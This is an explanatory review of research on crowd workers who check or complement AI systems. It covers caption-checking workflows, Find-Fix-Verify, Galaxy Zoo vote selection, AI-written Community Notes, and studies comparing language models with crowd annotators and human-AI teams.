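# Crowd workers as checkers and components of AI systems, and whether they improve results

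## How people are used inside AI systems, and what counts as an improvement

In human computation, a computer program sends the steps it does badly to people and uses their answers as data. For example, a program that writes captions for photographs can ask a stranger on the internet whether each caption fits its picture, and wait for a yes or no before publishing it. The modern use of the term goes back to Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis, which was about using people for "problems that computers cannot yet solve". *Human Computation* (Quinn and Bederson, 2011) drew two conditions from the definitions then in use. The problem must be one that a computer might someday solve, and the system must direct the work. Wikipedia doesn't meet the second condition, because its contributors choose which articles to write.

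Most of the people in these systems are crowd workers, who sign up on an online platform and do short tasks for pay. A crowd worker who judges whether an AI output is acceptable is a checker, or human verifier. Researchers disagree about whether checkers still make results better. When programs captioned photographs badly, almost any attentive person could improve the captions. Current models beat crowd workers on many tasks, so a person who overrules one may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

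### The jobs a person can have

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied an image-captioning program whose sentence-writing component rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as improbable and produced a caption about a person instead.

In the simplest job, the checker sees the photograph and the caption and approves or rejects the caption. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes this job as a function that takes the input, the machine's output and whatever else the person knows, and returns "accept" or "reject". Its running example is a forum moderator who sees a message that the machine has flagged and agrees or disagrees with the flag. Rejecting the teddy bear caption keeps it from the user but leaves the photograph without a caption, so the designer still has to decide what happens next.

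A worker who corrects a machine's caption might change "person" to "teddy bear" and leave the rest alone. A worker who replaces the caption writes a new one, often without having seen the machine's. Pay reflects the different effort these jobs take. In *Complementing the Execution of AI Systems with Human Computation*, Kamar and Manikonda (2017) paid one cent for judging a caption, another four for correcting it and eight for writing a new one. Their captioning workflow chains all of these jobs together.

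People can also break ties when a program gives several captions similar scores or when two models disagree. Nushi and colleagues showed workers the program's ten best captions in random order, let each worker choose up to three, and took the caption with the most votes. The workers' choice differed from the program's top-ranked caption for 76.9% of the images. Workers can only choose from the captions they are shown, so if none of the ten mentions a teddy bear in the image, voting can't correct the omission.

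Finally, a person can answer only the items that the AI is unsure of. The program gives each caption a confidence score, publishes the captions with high scores and sends the rest to people. Deciding item by item whose answer to use is called routing. The teddy bear photograph reaches a person only if the program has low confidence in "a person wearing glasses". If its confidence is high, the wrong caption goes straight to the user. Routing can work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check facts and found that the model was more accurate than people where its confidence was high and less accurate where it was low.

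A hybrid workflow is a fixed sequence of machine and human steps that yields one output. The human step needn't come last. Nushi and colleagues also had workers repair the output of single components, such as the list of objects that the program had detected in the picture. In the teddy bear photograph, the program had wrongly detected a computer. After workers removed "computer" from the list, the sentence-writing component produced its caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original. The workers' correction was right, but it made the final result worse because the later components had not changed.

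### Checks before delivery, for training and for measurement

A crowd worker's yes-or-no answer can become training data, help evaluate or debug a model, or be used inside a running system. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, treats these as separate uses of crowd work.

When workers check a running system's output before the user sees it, they can stop a bad caption, but the user has to wait. By 2011 researchers had cut the delay in reaching a crowd worker to under a second by keeping workers on retainer. A check that becomes training data doesn't improve the caption for the user whose photograph prompted it, but it may help users of the next version of the model. A check that only measures accuracy changes neither the caption nor the model.

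Nushi and colleagues used crowd workers to measure the performance of an image-captioning program, not to improve the captions its users received. The workers found 57.8% of the program's captions for 1,000 images satisfactory. The researchers then fed the workers' repairs back through the program to see which component was most worth improving. Repairs to the object detector improved results by 18%, repairs to the language component by 3%, and repairs to the component that ranks the finished captions by 27%. These results were useful to the program's designers, who had expected the detector to matter most.

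The same workers' judgments can serve more than one purpose. Kamar and Manikonda trained a model on the verdicts from their workflow to predict whether a person would find a given caption satisfactory. This was an early AI verifier, a model that does the checker's job, and they suggested that an accurate one could take over the approve-or-reject step.

Evidence about one use doesn't carry over to another, because the same mistake has different effects in each. If a worker makes a mistake when checking an output before delivery, it reaches one user. In a training set, the same mistake can teach the model to repeat it, and in a test set it distorts the model's score.

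### Crowd platforms and the committee answer

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform researchers have used most, is a market for small tasks. A requester posts a task with a price and may limit it to workers in a certain country or to those whose earlier work other requesters approved, say, 97% of the time. Workers choose from the posted tasks and are paid once the requester has reviewed and approved their work. Around 2011, about 90% of the tasks there paid ten cents or less, according to Quinn and Bederson. Prolific, a British platform, focuses on connecting researchers with participants, and researchers in several recent studies recruited their checkers there. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) offered $15 for a session of about an hour and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people.

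One person's click is weak evidence because the worker may be careless, confused or mistaken. Requesters therefore ask several people about the same item and take the most common answer, called the committee answer. More elaborate methods weight each vote by the worker's estimated reliability. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected three to five answers per question. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time and committees 49.9%. On a set of questions about sabotage by AI agents, however, committees did slightly worse than individuals.

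Comparisons can also mislead when one group has more judgements per question than another. Shi and colleagues compared people who had AI help with people who had none, and noticed that on one dataset, leftover data had given the unaided group 7.26 judgements per question, against about 3.15 for the others. Votes that combined more judgements were more accurate, and this alone reversed the apparent effect of the AI's help until the researchers removed the extra judgements.

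### Four meanings of "better"

Measuring accuracy requires a reference answer, one that counts as correct. Factual questions usually have one, but captions don't, so Kamar and Manikonda had other crowd workers judge the captions. In their study, "better" means that more of these workers were satisfied.

Once there is a way to grade, people who claim that checkers improve a system may mean any of four things:

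- The workflow is more accurate than the AI alone.
- It is more accurate than people alone.
- It is more accurate than the better of the two. This is complementarity.
- It is worth its cost.

To distinguish these, suppose an AI and a committee of crowd workers each answer the same 1,000 questions, and the committee doesn't see the AI's answers.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
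| AI right | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| AI wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The AI's accuracy is 80% and the committee's is 75%. On 100 of the 1,000 questions, the people are right and the AI is wrong. Shi and colleagues call this share, here 10%, the opportunity, because using the human answer on those questions would fix an error. On another 150, the AI is right and the people are wrong. That share, 15%, is the risk, because using the human answer there would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On the other 750, accuracy is the same whichever answer the system uses.

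The oracle is a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever either source has one. It fails only on the 100 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 90%. Nobody can build it, because it would need the right answers in advance, but its score is the upper limit for any method of choosing between the two sources. That score equals the AI's 80% plus the opportunity (10 points), or the people's 75% plus the risk (15 points). The oracle's lead over the better source is therefore always the smaller of opportunity and risk, in this case 10 points.

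A real router captures some of the opportunity and incurs some of the risk. The workflow's accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the share of all questions on which the router replaces a wrong AI answer with a correct human one, minus the share on which it replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong human one. Suppose it sends 200 of the 1,000 questions to people. If those include 60 on which only the people are right and 30 on which only the AI is right, the workflow gets 800 + 60 − 30 = 830 questions right. That is 83%, which is higher than the accuracy of either the AI or the people alone.

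Suppose instead that the router chooses badly, and the 200 questions it picks include 20 that only the people get right and 40 that only the AI gets right. The workflow now scores 78%, which is worse than the AI alone but still better than people alone, so someone who compared it only with people would report a success.

It is easier for a workflow combining people and AI to beat the weaker of the two than the stronger. If the AI alone scores 75% and people alone score 80%, a workflow that scores 78% beats the AI but not the people. That was the usual situation with image captions ten years ago. When the AI is stronger, beating people alone proves very little, and beating the AI alone is harder. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reported from a large meta-analysis that combinations often did worse on decision tasks than the better of people and AI alone, though the studies analyzed predate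 today's models.

Cost can reverse any of these verdicts. Kamar and Manikonda express this as net utility, which is the value of a satisfactory result times the chance of delivering one, minus what the workers cost. If three workers judge each of the 200 routed questions for ten cents apiece, the total is $60. The good router gets 30 more answers right than the AI alone, so each extra right answer costs $2. That is probably a waste of money for a holiday photograph's caption, but very cheap for a safety decision. Where people score 80% and the workflow 78%, having people judge all 1,000 questions costs $300, while the workflow costs $60. An operator may well accept 20 fewer right answers to save $240, even though the workflow fails the complementarity test.

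The possible gain depends on whether people and the AI fail on different questions, so measuring it takes a question-by-question comparison, not just the two accuracy totals. An AI at 80% and people at 75% could also both be right on 740 of 1,000 questions, with only the AI right on 60, only the people right on 10, and neither right on 190. The oracle would then reach 81%, so even perfect routing would add only one percentage point to the AI's accuracy.

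Two recent studies made one, both with committees that had not seen the AI's answers. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, and the figures for Shi and colleagues are for Anthropic's Sonnet.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 952 | 3,957 |
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Only the people right (opportunity) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
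| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| AI accuracy | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Committee accuracy | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Oracle accuracy | 77.8% | 78.0% |

People therefore have an opportunity to improve on the AI's answers to roughly one question in ten, even where the AI is far more accurate than they are, but that opportunity is hard to use. Xu and colleagues' best routing of unaided human answers reached 69.3% accuracy. This technically counts as complementarity, but the gain over the AI is about four questions out of 952, and the researchers say their study was too small to detect an effect of that size.

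Both teams also chose questions that AI finds hard. Shi and colleagues wanted datasets on which a trial model scored below 70%, and rejected one on which models already scored 95.8%. Xu and colleagues left a set of factual questions out of their routing tests because the AI got 98.3% of them right. The gain from human checking can't exceed the AI's error rate, so even perfect checkers with a perfect router could have added at most 1.7 points on those questions.

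## The view that crowd checks make AI systems better

The researchers who first put crowd workers inside AI systems had many machine errors to correct. An image captioner that was among the winners of a 2015 contest still produced unsatisfactory captions for about two photographs in three, and almost anyone could see what was wrong with them. But the case for human checks doesn't require the AI to be that bad. It has four premises:

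- Judging an answer is easier than producing one, so people can catch mistakes in work they couldn't have done themselves.
- Correcting a flawed answer is easier than starting afresh, so even a wrong AI output saves effort.
- When several people judge the same item, their individual mistakes cancel out.
- The record of what people corrected shows developers what to fix.

If all four are true, checkers improve current results and help developers build a better AI. Vaughan added that people can be expected to succeed where machines fail because they can draw on common sense, life experience and flexible reasoning. Her examples of systems that benefited include real-time speech captioning and political forecasting.

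### Judging and producing

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends a writer's text to workers on Mechanical Turk. One command shortens a paragraph, another proofreads it, and a third passes on whatever instruction the writer types. No AI writes anything, so the workers check each other's writing, but Kamar and Manikonda later cited the design as a forerunner of their own.

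Such a tool would work poorly if it simply sent the text to a crowd and asked for improvements. In a commentary on the paper, Kittur (2015) asked readers to imagine 100 workers told to improve anything they find in a manuscript. They would duplicate each other's work and pull the text in different directions, and many would do the job badly. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, corrected only the spelling of "comradeship", probably the only word the browser had underlined. Another replaced "dominant" with a string of ten synonyms.

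Their remedy was a sequence called Find-Fix-Verify, which gives each stage to different workers:

1. **Find.** Ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs attention. The program keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers rewrite each of those passages. They can read the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentences that contain the passage.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers see the rewrites in random order and vote, either for the best one or against the bad ones. Nobody who wrote a rewrite can vote on that paragraph.

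The first two stages are separate because a worker who both finds and fixes errors will choose the easiest error to fix. When the program picks the passage, even a lazy worker has to deal with hard errors.

To test the proofreader, the researchers marked 49 errors in five texts by hand. The crowd caught 33 of them and Word's grammar checker caught 15. Together they caught 40, so people caught 25 errors that Word missed, and Word caught 7 that people missed. People could therefore improve on Word's result for about half of all the errors, whereas recent studies of modern AI have found room for such improvement on only one question in ten. These figures don't show how often either checker flagged a correct phrase. The crowd also found a grammatical error in the paper itself that Word, eight authors and six reviewers had all missed.

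Bernstein and colleagues also concluded from the results that workers are much better at verifying than at writing. Of the 62 corrections that workers suggested, 28 were ungrammatical, so picking one at random would have failed nearly half the time. After the vote, the proofreader had correctly fixed 29 of the 33 errors it had caught.

Their data on shortening are less encouraging. Workers suggested 126 shorter versions of passages, and 37 of these were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of the 37, but also 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, so the ungrammatical share fell from 29% to 20%. The voters misjudged 33 of the 126 suggestions, or 26%, an error rate only slightly below the writers' 29%.

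The difference probably comes from the voters' tasks. In proofreading they chose the best of several rewrites, so the result was good as long as one rewrite was good and enough voters recognized it. In shortening they had to flag every bad suggestion. A checker who must approve or reject a single AI output is in the same position as the shortening voters. The proofreading result is therefore better evidence for letting people choose among several AI outputs than for asking them to approve one.

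Find-Fix-Verify was inexpensive by the standards of professional editing, but it was slow. Shortening an average paragraph cost $1.41, of which $0.38 paid for the votes. The work itself took about two minutes in total, but the typical wait for workers to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes. The design also could not prevent some errors. In one technical passage, two groups of workers cut two parallel phrases inconsistently because neither group could see the other's work.

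### How many judgements are enough

Voting cancels only the mistakes that voters don't share, and each extra vote costs money or draws on volunteers' goodwill. On the website Galaxy Zoo, unpaid volunteers classify photographs from a sky survey as showing, for example, an elliptical galaxy, a spiral galaxy or a star. By 2012 they had cast more than 34 million votes on 886,000 galaxies. In *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012) examined how many of those votes the project needed.

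They built a program that uses two predictive models. The first estimates the probability of each possible answer from the votes so far and 453 measurements of the galaxy made by image-analysis software. The second predicts the next volunteer's vote. The program uses both to simulate 2,000 ways the voting might continue, and collects another vote if the expected value of continuing is higher than the value of stopping now.

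Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, each vote costs half a cent, and the program estimates an 80% chance that its answer is correct. If 20 more votes would raise its expected accuracy to 95%, they are worth 15 cents and cost 10, so the program should collect them. It has to consider many future votes together because one vote is weak evidence. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed the program's answer, so a program that considered only the next vote would have stopped immediately.

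The researchers tested the program on 1,000 galaxies with a total of 44,350 recorded votes. It reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, and with 47% it was as accurate as with all of them. When votes were expensive, though, no version of the program did better than one that collected no votes and relied on the image software.

Accuracy here means how often the program correctly predicted the full crowd's verdict. That verdict was the class that at least 80% of a galaxy's volunteers had chosen, or "undecidable" if no class reached 80%. Experts agreed with the classes chosen this way more than 90% of the time. Kamar and colleagues showed that a machine can save more than half of the volunteers' effort, but because their study treats the crowd's verdict as correct, it cannot show that people and machine together are more accurate than the crowd.

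### Correcting a caption or writing a new one

The fullest test of the view came from Kamar and Manikonda, who used a strong captioner for its time. Evaluations that compared its captions with ones written by people had found 66% of them unsatisfactory. The researchers took 1,000 photographs and built a workflow with four settings:

| Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | How many workers judge the machine's caption and then rewrite it |
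| *T* | The share of approvals above which the workflow stops and delivers the machine's caption |
| *g* | How many workers write a new caption without seeing the machine's |
| *s* | How many workers judge each caption that a person has written |

Each of the *v* workers must either correct the machine's caption, if they reject it, or write a different satisfactory caption, if they approve it. Kamar and Manikonda made the two tasks equally laborious so that nobody could save effort by approving.

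If *v* is 3, *T* is 0.6, *g* is 2 and *s* is 3, captioning the photograph of the teddy bear wearing glasses costs either 15 or 46 cents. Three workers first judge the machine's caption for one cent each and rewrite it for another four cents each, which comes to 15 cents. If two of them approve the machine's caption, the share is 67%, which is above *T*, so the workflow delivers that caption and stops. If only one approves, two more workers write new captions at eight cents each, which adds 16 cents. Three workers then judge each of the five human captions at a cent per judgement, which adds another 15 cents and brings the total to 46. The user gets the human caption with the highest share of approvals.

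More workers at each stage should produce better captions, but they also cost more. Kamar and Manikonda looked for the settings with the highest net utility, which is the caption's expected value minus the workers' pay.

They collected ten judgements of each caption, ten rewrites and five new captions for each photograph, then simulated smaller workflows by drawing at random from these records, so they did not need to run every version. With *v*, *g* and *s* each between 0 and 5 and six possible values of *T*, there were 1,296 combinations to compare. Records for as few as five photographs were enough to find good settings. Collecting those records paid for itself after 50 further photographs if a satisfactory caption was worth $1, and after 13 if it was worth $3.

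The best workflow had a higher net utility than the captioner alone at every value tested for a good caption, and the advantage grew with that value. At $6, the workflow's net utility was up to 1.5 times the captioner's. In an invented example, the machine satisfies people half the time, so its net utility at $6 is $3.00. A workflow that satisfies them 80% of the time and costs 30 cents per photograph has a net utility of $4.80 − $0.30 = $4.50, or 1.5 times as much. If a good caption were worth only 50 cents, the machine alone would do better, with a net utility of 25 cents against the workflow's 10 cents.

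Kamar and Manikonda also found support for the idea that correcting is easier than starting afresh. Workers who judged the results rated rewritten captions higher than new ones, even though the researchers paid more for the new ones. The best workflow that used the machine's captions also beat the best one that ignored them. The researchers suggested this may be because editing a sentence takes less mental effort than composing one, and because even a wrong caption shows the worker how long and detailed a caption should be.

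These results have several limits. The judges were also crowd workers, so any taste they shared with the writers counted as quality. The instructions described a satisfactory caption as one that would let a blind person understand the picture, but the judges could see it. Kamar and Manikonda assumed the $6 rather than measuring what a caption was worth to a user, and they valued an unsatisfactory caption at zero, as if it did no harm. Where a wrong output is worse than none, checks are worth more than this calculation implies.

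The most important limit is that the captioner was weak. Kamar and Manikonda simulated better captioners by removing the photographs with the worst machine captions and choosing the settings again. As the captioner improved, the best workflow spent less on people while the quality of its output stayed about the same. They presented this as a gradual path to full automation. This result also means their argument for human checks weakens as the AI improves, even if all four premises hold.

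### What developers can learn from corrections

Every approval or rejection in this workflow also records where the captioner succeeds or fails. Kamar and Manikonda trained and tested their AI verifier on five verdicts for each of 10,000 captions. The verifier predicted a worker's verdict better than chance when it used the captioner's internal scores, such as how confidently the captioner had recognized each object. A second worker's verdict still predicted the first worker's more accurately. The verifier matched that accuracy only when the researchers added information about how the first worker had judged other captions. It therefore had to learn, in part, individual workers' tastes, which are not evidence of whether a caption is right.

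The workers' rewrites offer more detail than their verdicts. For 44.3% of the 1,000 photographs, most workers rejected the machine's caption and approved a corrected version. Kamar and Manikonda compared the two captions to see which kinds of words had changed. The captioner's most common mistake was naming the wrong object, followed by errors with prepositions and activities. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from better object detection than from better counting or adjectives.

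Developers can still choose the wrong component to fix from this kind of record. In Nushi and colleagues' repair experiment, fixing the component that ranks finished captions helped more than fixing the object detector. A wrong noun in the final caption may come from the detector, but the ranker may also have ranked a better caption too low. Corrections to the output show what went wrong, but finding the cause takes a further experiment. Developers can also skip the diagnosis and train the next model directly on the corrections, which works only if the corrections are good.

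### People behind commercial products

Companies have also put crowd workers inside products. Bernstein and colleagues mentioned Amazon Remembers, which let customers send a phone photograph of something they wanted to find for sale. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked for the matching product, and the customer received a result with little or no further interaction.

A product like this is evidence of demand. Amazon paid people for the matches, presumably because software couldn't find them well enough or would have cost too much to develop. But the service's existence doesn't show how often the workers were right, or how often software would have been right about the same photographs. To measure a gain in accuracy, someone would have to test both on the same pictures of known products. Companies may also keep people in a product for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as collecting training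 data or reassuring customers. Customers who don't know that people are involved may credit the AI with work it didn't do.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is probably the largest current system in which people check AI output before the public sees it. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post for everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The raters do the same checking job as paid crowd workers, but they are volunteers.

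In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that people and language models should both write notes, but only people should rate them. They thought this would probably produce more effective notes and more trust than people or models alone. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. According to the news site Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

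The most detailed account of how this works is *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the program at its operator, SpaceXAI. The company's own AI writer is the largest, and in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of approved notes per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86%. AI writers and people often covered different posts. Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

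Most of the checking happens before any person sees a note. In the largest stream of posts that month, SpaceXAI's system drafted notes for 76,787 posts, and AI verifiers rejected most of the drafts. One of these verifiers predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, much as Kamar and Manikonda's model predicted whether workers would approve a caption. The system submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and raters approved a note on 946 of them, or 10.5%. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three.

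Many notes fail because too few people rate them, so the pass rate of one in ten makes the human check look stricter than it is. A note needs about ten ratings to be approved, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer. Miller and colleagues treat raters' time as scarce, which is why much of their system consists of models that decide what not to show raters.

The check also happens partly in public, so it can't protect people who see the output before raters finish. Columbia Journalism Review reported on a false note by an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the program's top contributors. The false claim spread through a screenshot that someone took while raters were still assessing the note.

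Researchers disagree about how well AI notes do with raters, mainly because they compare different things. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covered the first seven months, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. Raters approved 18.0% of these, more than double the rate for notes by people. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. Raters approved 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

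Timing explains at least part of that second result. Li and Bakker's AI writer could write a note only after enough users had flagged the post, and on posts with both human and AI notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and the scoring formula favors notes with many ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

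These figures measure whether people with different political views find a note helpful, which is what the program asks them, not whether the note is true. Li and Bakker's data show how raters can find notes more helpful without the notes being more accurate. Raters who gave reasons for their ratings praised the AI notes more often for good sources and unbiased language. But among the raters who had reservations about a note, 24.0% marked the AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% marked the human notes as incorrect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters also judged AI notes unnecessary more often, in many cases because the AI had corrected a joke.

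There is some evidence that approved notes are accurate. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. However, people wrote those notes, and there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines.

The comparisons between AI and human writers also show that AI can write notes people like, but they don't test whether raters improve the AI's output. For that, experts would have to grade a random sample of AI notes without seeing the ratings, to check whether the approved notes are accurate more often than the rest. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker report such a test. Until someone does, Community Notes is good evidence that human checks can operate at scale on current AI output, but weak evidence that they make it more accurate.

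## The view that strong AI makes crowd checks useless or harmful

Kamar and Manikonda expected people to have less to do as captioning programs improved. Some researchers now think that on many tasks people have nothing to add. They argue that current models answer more questions correctly than ordinary crowd workers do, so if workers have the last word, they will replace more right answers than wrong ones. Checking also takes time and money, so on this view it would be a waste even if it changed no answers.

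Researchers can test directly whether an AI scores higher than crowd workers. But a higher score doesn't show that workers shouldn't have the last word. A checker who is right less often than the AI could still improve the result by overruling it only on questions they know well, and a checker who never overrules it does no harm. The argument therefore also needs evidence about what people do when they are free to overrule an AI.

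### ChatGPT against Mechanical Turk

The best-known evidence for the first claim is *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The study used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant to the subject, which of six topics it covered, and whether its writer wanted to keep or repeal Section 230, a US law on internet platforms. Trained political science students provided the reference answers, and the researchers scored only the texts on which two students agreed.

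The students, the crowd workers and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, all received the same instructions. Two crowd workers labeled each text. Workers had to be in the United States, have an approval rate above 90% and hold "Master" status, which Amazon awards to workers on Mechanical Turk.

ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers' on average, though it did not beat them on every task. Each of its labels cost about a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. But its accuracy on the relevance tasks ranged from 59% to 83%, depending on the set of texts.

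ChatGPT was also more consistent. Two runs on the same text gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% with less randomness, while two students agreed 79% of the time and two workers 56%. But a model can give the same wrong label twice, so asking it again does less to cancel errors than asking a second person, whose mistakes may be different.

*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists several similar results. In one study, GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three labeling tasks and matched them on the other two. In another, both ChatGPT and open-source models labeled tweets and news articles better than Mechanical Turk workers did.

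### GPT-4 against a well-run crowd

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, argued that the early comparisons were unfair to crowd work. Several selected workers by Master status alone, which earlier research had found ineffective, and did not remove careless workers during data collection. Most scored workers individually instead of combining their answers. Some also used datasets with published labels that the models could have seen in training.

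He and colleagues took 200 biomedical papers from 2022 or later, which were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, and divided their abstracts into 3,177 segments. Workers sorted each segment into one of five classes: background, purpose, method, finding or other. To qualify, they had to watch a tutorial and label a practice abstract. The researchers posted the work in four batches, spot-checked ten abstracts in each and excluded workers who did badly. They tested two versions of the labeling interface, with 20 workers per segment on each, and collected 127,080 labels from 415 people. They then tried eight methods of combining the labels, including a simple majority vote.

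The best crowd result was 81.5%, and GPT-4 scored 83.6%. GPT-4 scored only about two points higher than the crowd, compared with 25 points for the model Gilardi and colleagues tested, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model. The two studies used different tasks, so better crowd management may not explain the whole difference.

When the researchers combined GPT-4's labels with the workers' labels, the best method reached 87.5% accuracy. This complementarity was possible because GPT-4 and the crowd made errors on different segments. The crowd was better at recognizing findings, and GPT-4 was better at the other four classes. The workers had not seen GPT-4's labels, and no single worker made the final decision. A crowd that is less accurate than a model can therefore still add accuracy when a program combines their answers.

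The 3.9-point gain was expensive, though. It amounts to about 124 more correct segments and took 63,540 labels from one of the two interfaces, or about 500 labels per extra correct segment. At an assumed price of one cent per label, that is $5 each. Fewer labels might have worked almost as well. Only two of the eight methods beat GPT-4, and a requester without reference answers would not know in advance which ones to use.

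GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. Newer models also beat the committees in the two 2026 studies, by less than three points in Shi and colleagues' data and by 19 in Xu and colleagues'. The first claim is well supported, but the gap varies widely with the task and with how the requester runs the crowd.

### Experiments in which people could overrule the AI

Gilardi and colleagues' workers labeled texts from scratch, so they had no AI output to check. The largest body of evidence on people who can overrule an AI is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These covered 106 experiments, many with several conditions,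 and gave 370 effect sizes.

On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average effect was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), measured in Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers pool experiments that measure performance in different ways. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores in an experiment have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the better party alone.

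That does not mean that people made the AI worse, because in a third of the comparisons the better party was the human one. The supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), compares the combination with each party separately:

| Combination compared with | All 370 effect sizes | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
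| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| People alone | +0.63 | +0.74 | +0.40 |

Some figures that should be identical differ slightly because each row comes from a separate statistical model.

Across all the experiments, the combination did somewhat better than the AI alone, although the confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. The figure that supports the argument is −0.53, from experiments where the AI was better alone. In those, giving people the final decision usually lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. The combination beat both people and AI when people were better alone. The −0.23 figure is not proof that people make AI worse, because it is the wrong comparison for that claim.

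The results also varied widely around these averages. Among the 315 effect sizes that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the human-AI combination beat the AI alone in 165 and lost to it in 150. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in the main result came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform.

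More advanced AI did not necessarily lead to a bigger loss. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, the combination had an average effect of −0.59 in experiments with simple statistical models and −0.02 in those with deep learning, the technique behind current models. The average also rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, even though AI improved over that period. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments that use the strengths of both humans and AI.

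So how much better the AI is than the person seems to matter more than how advanced it is. The search ended only seven months after ChatGPT's release, and models now outperform crowd workers on more tasks than they did then. If people treat current models as participants treated the earlier ones, human decisions will now do harm on more tasks. But people may overrule a model less often once they know it is good, which would reduce the losses.

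### The fake hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the loss with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 30 hotel reviews was truthful or deceptive. The researchers assigned 25 people to each condition. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, so the researchers could control exactly how often it was right:

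| Type of review | Reviews | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 19 |
| Under 50 words | 5 | 2 |
| More than three exclamation marks | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 22 |

The AI was 73% accurate, although the researchers told workers it was 90% accurate. When a review was short or excited, one group also saw a note giving the AI's true accuracy for that type of review.

People alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. People with the AI were right 69% of the time, still four points below the AI alone. The 69% figure appears to come from the group that saw the notes. A worker who accepted every AI answer would have got 22 reviews right, but the average worker with the AI got about 21. A worker could end up with 21 by, for example, fixing two of the AI's eight errors but changing three of its right answers to wrong ones.

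Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust it. This is plausible, but the notes gave workers a way to do better without any skill at spotting fake reviews. There were only two possible answers, so when the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A worker who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the short and excited ones would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right, or 87%. On the short and excited reviews, however, workers who saw the notes did no better than workers with no AI. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes may not have made it clear enough what to do. A program could also follow the same rule without the workers.

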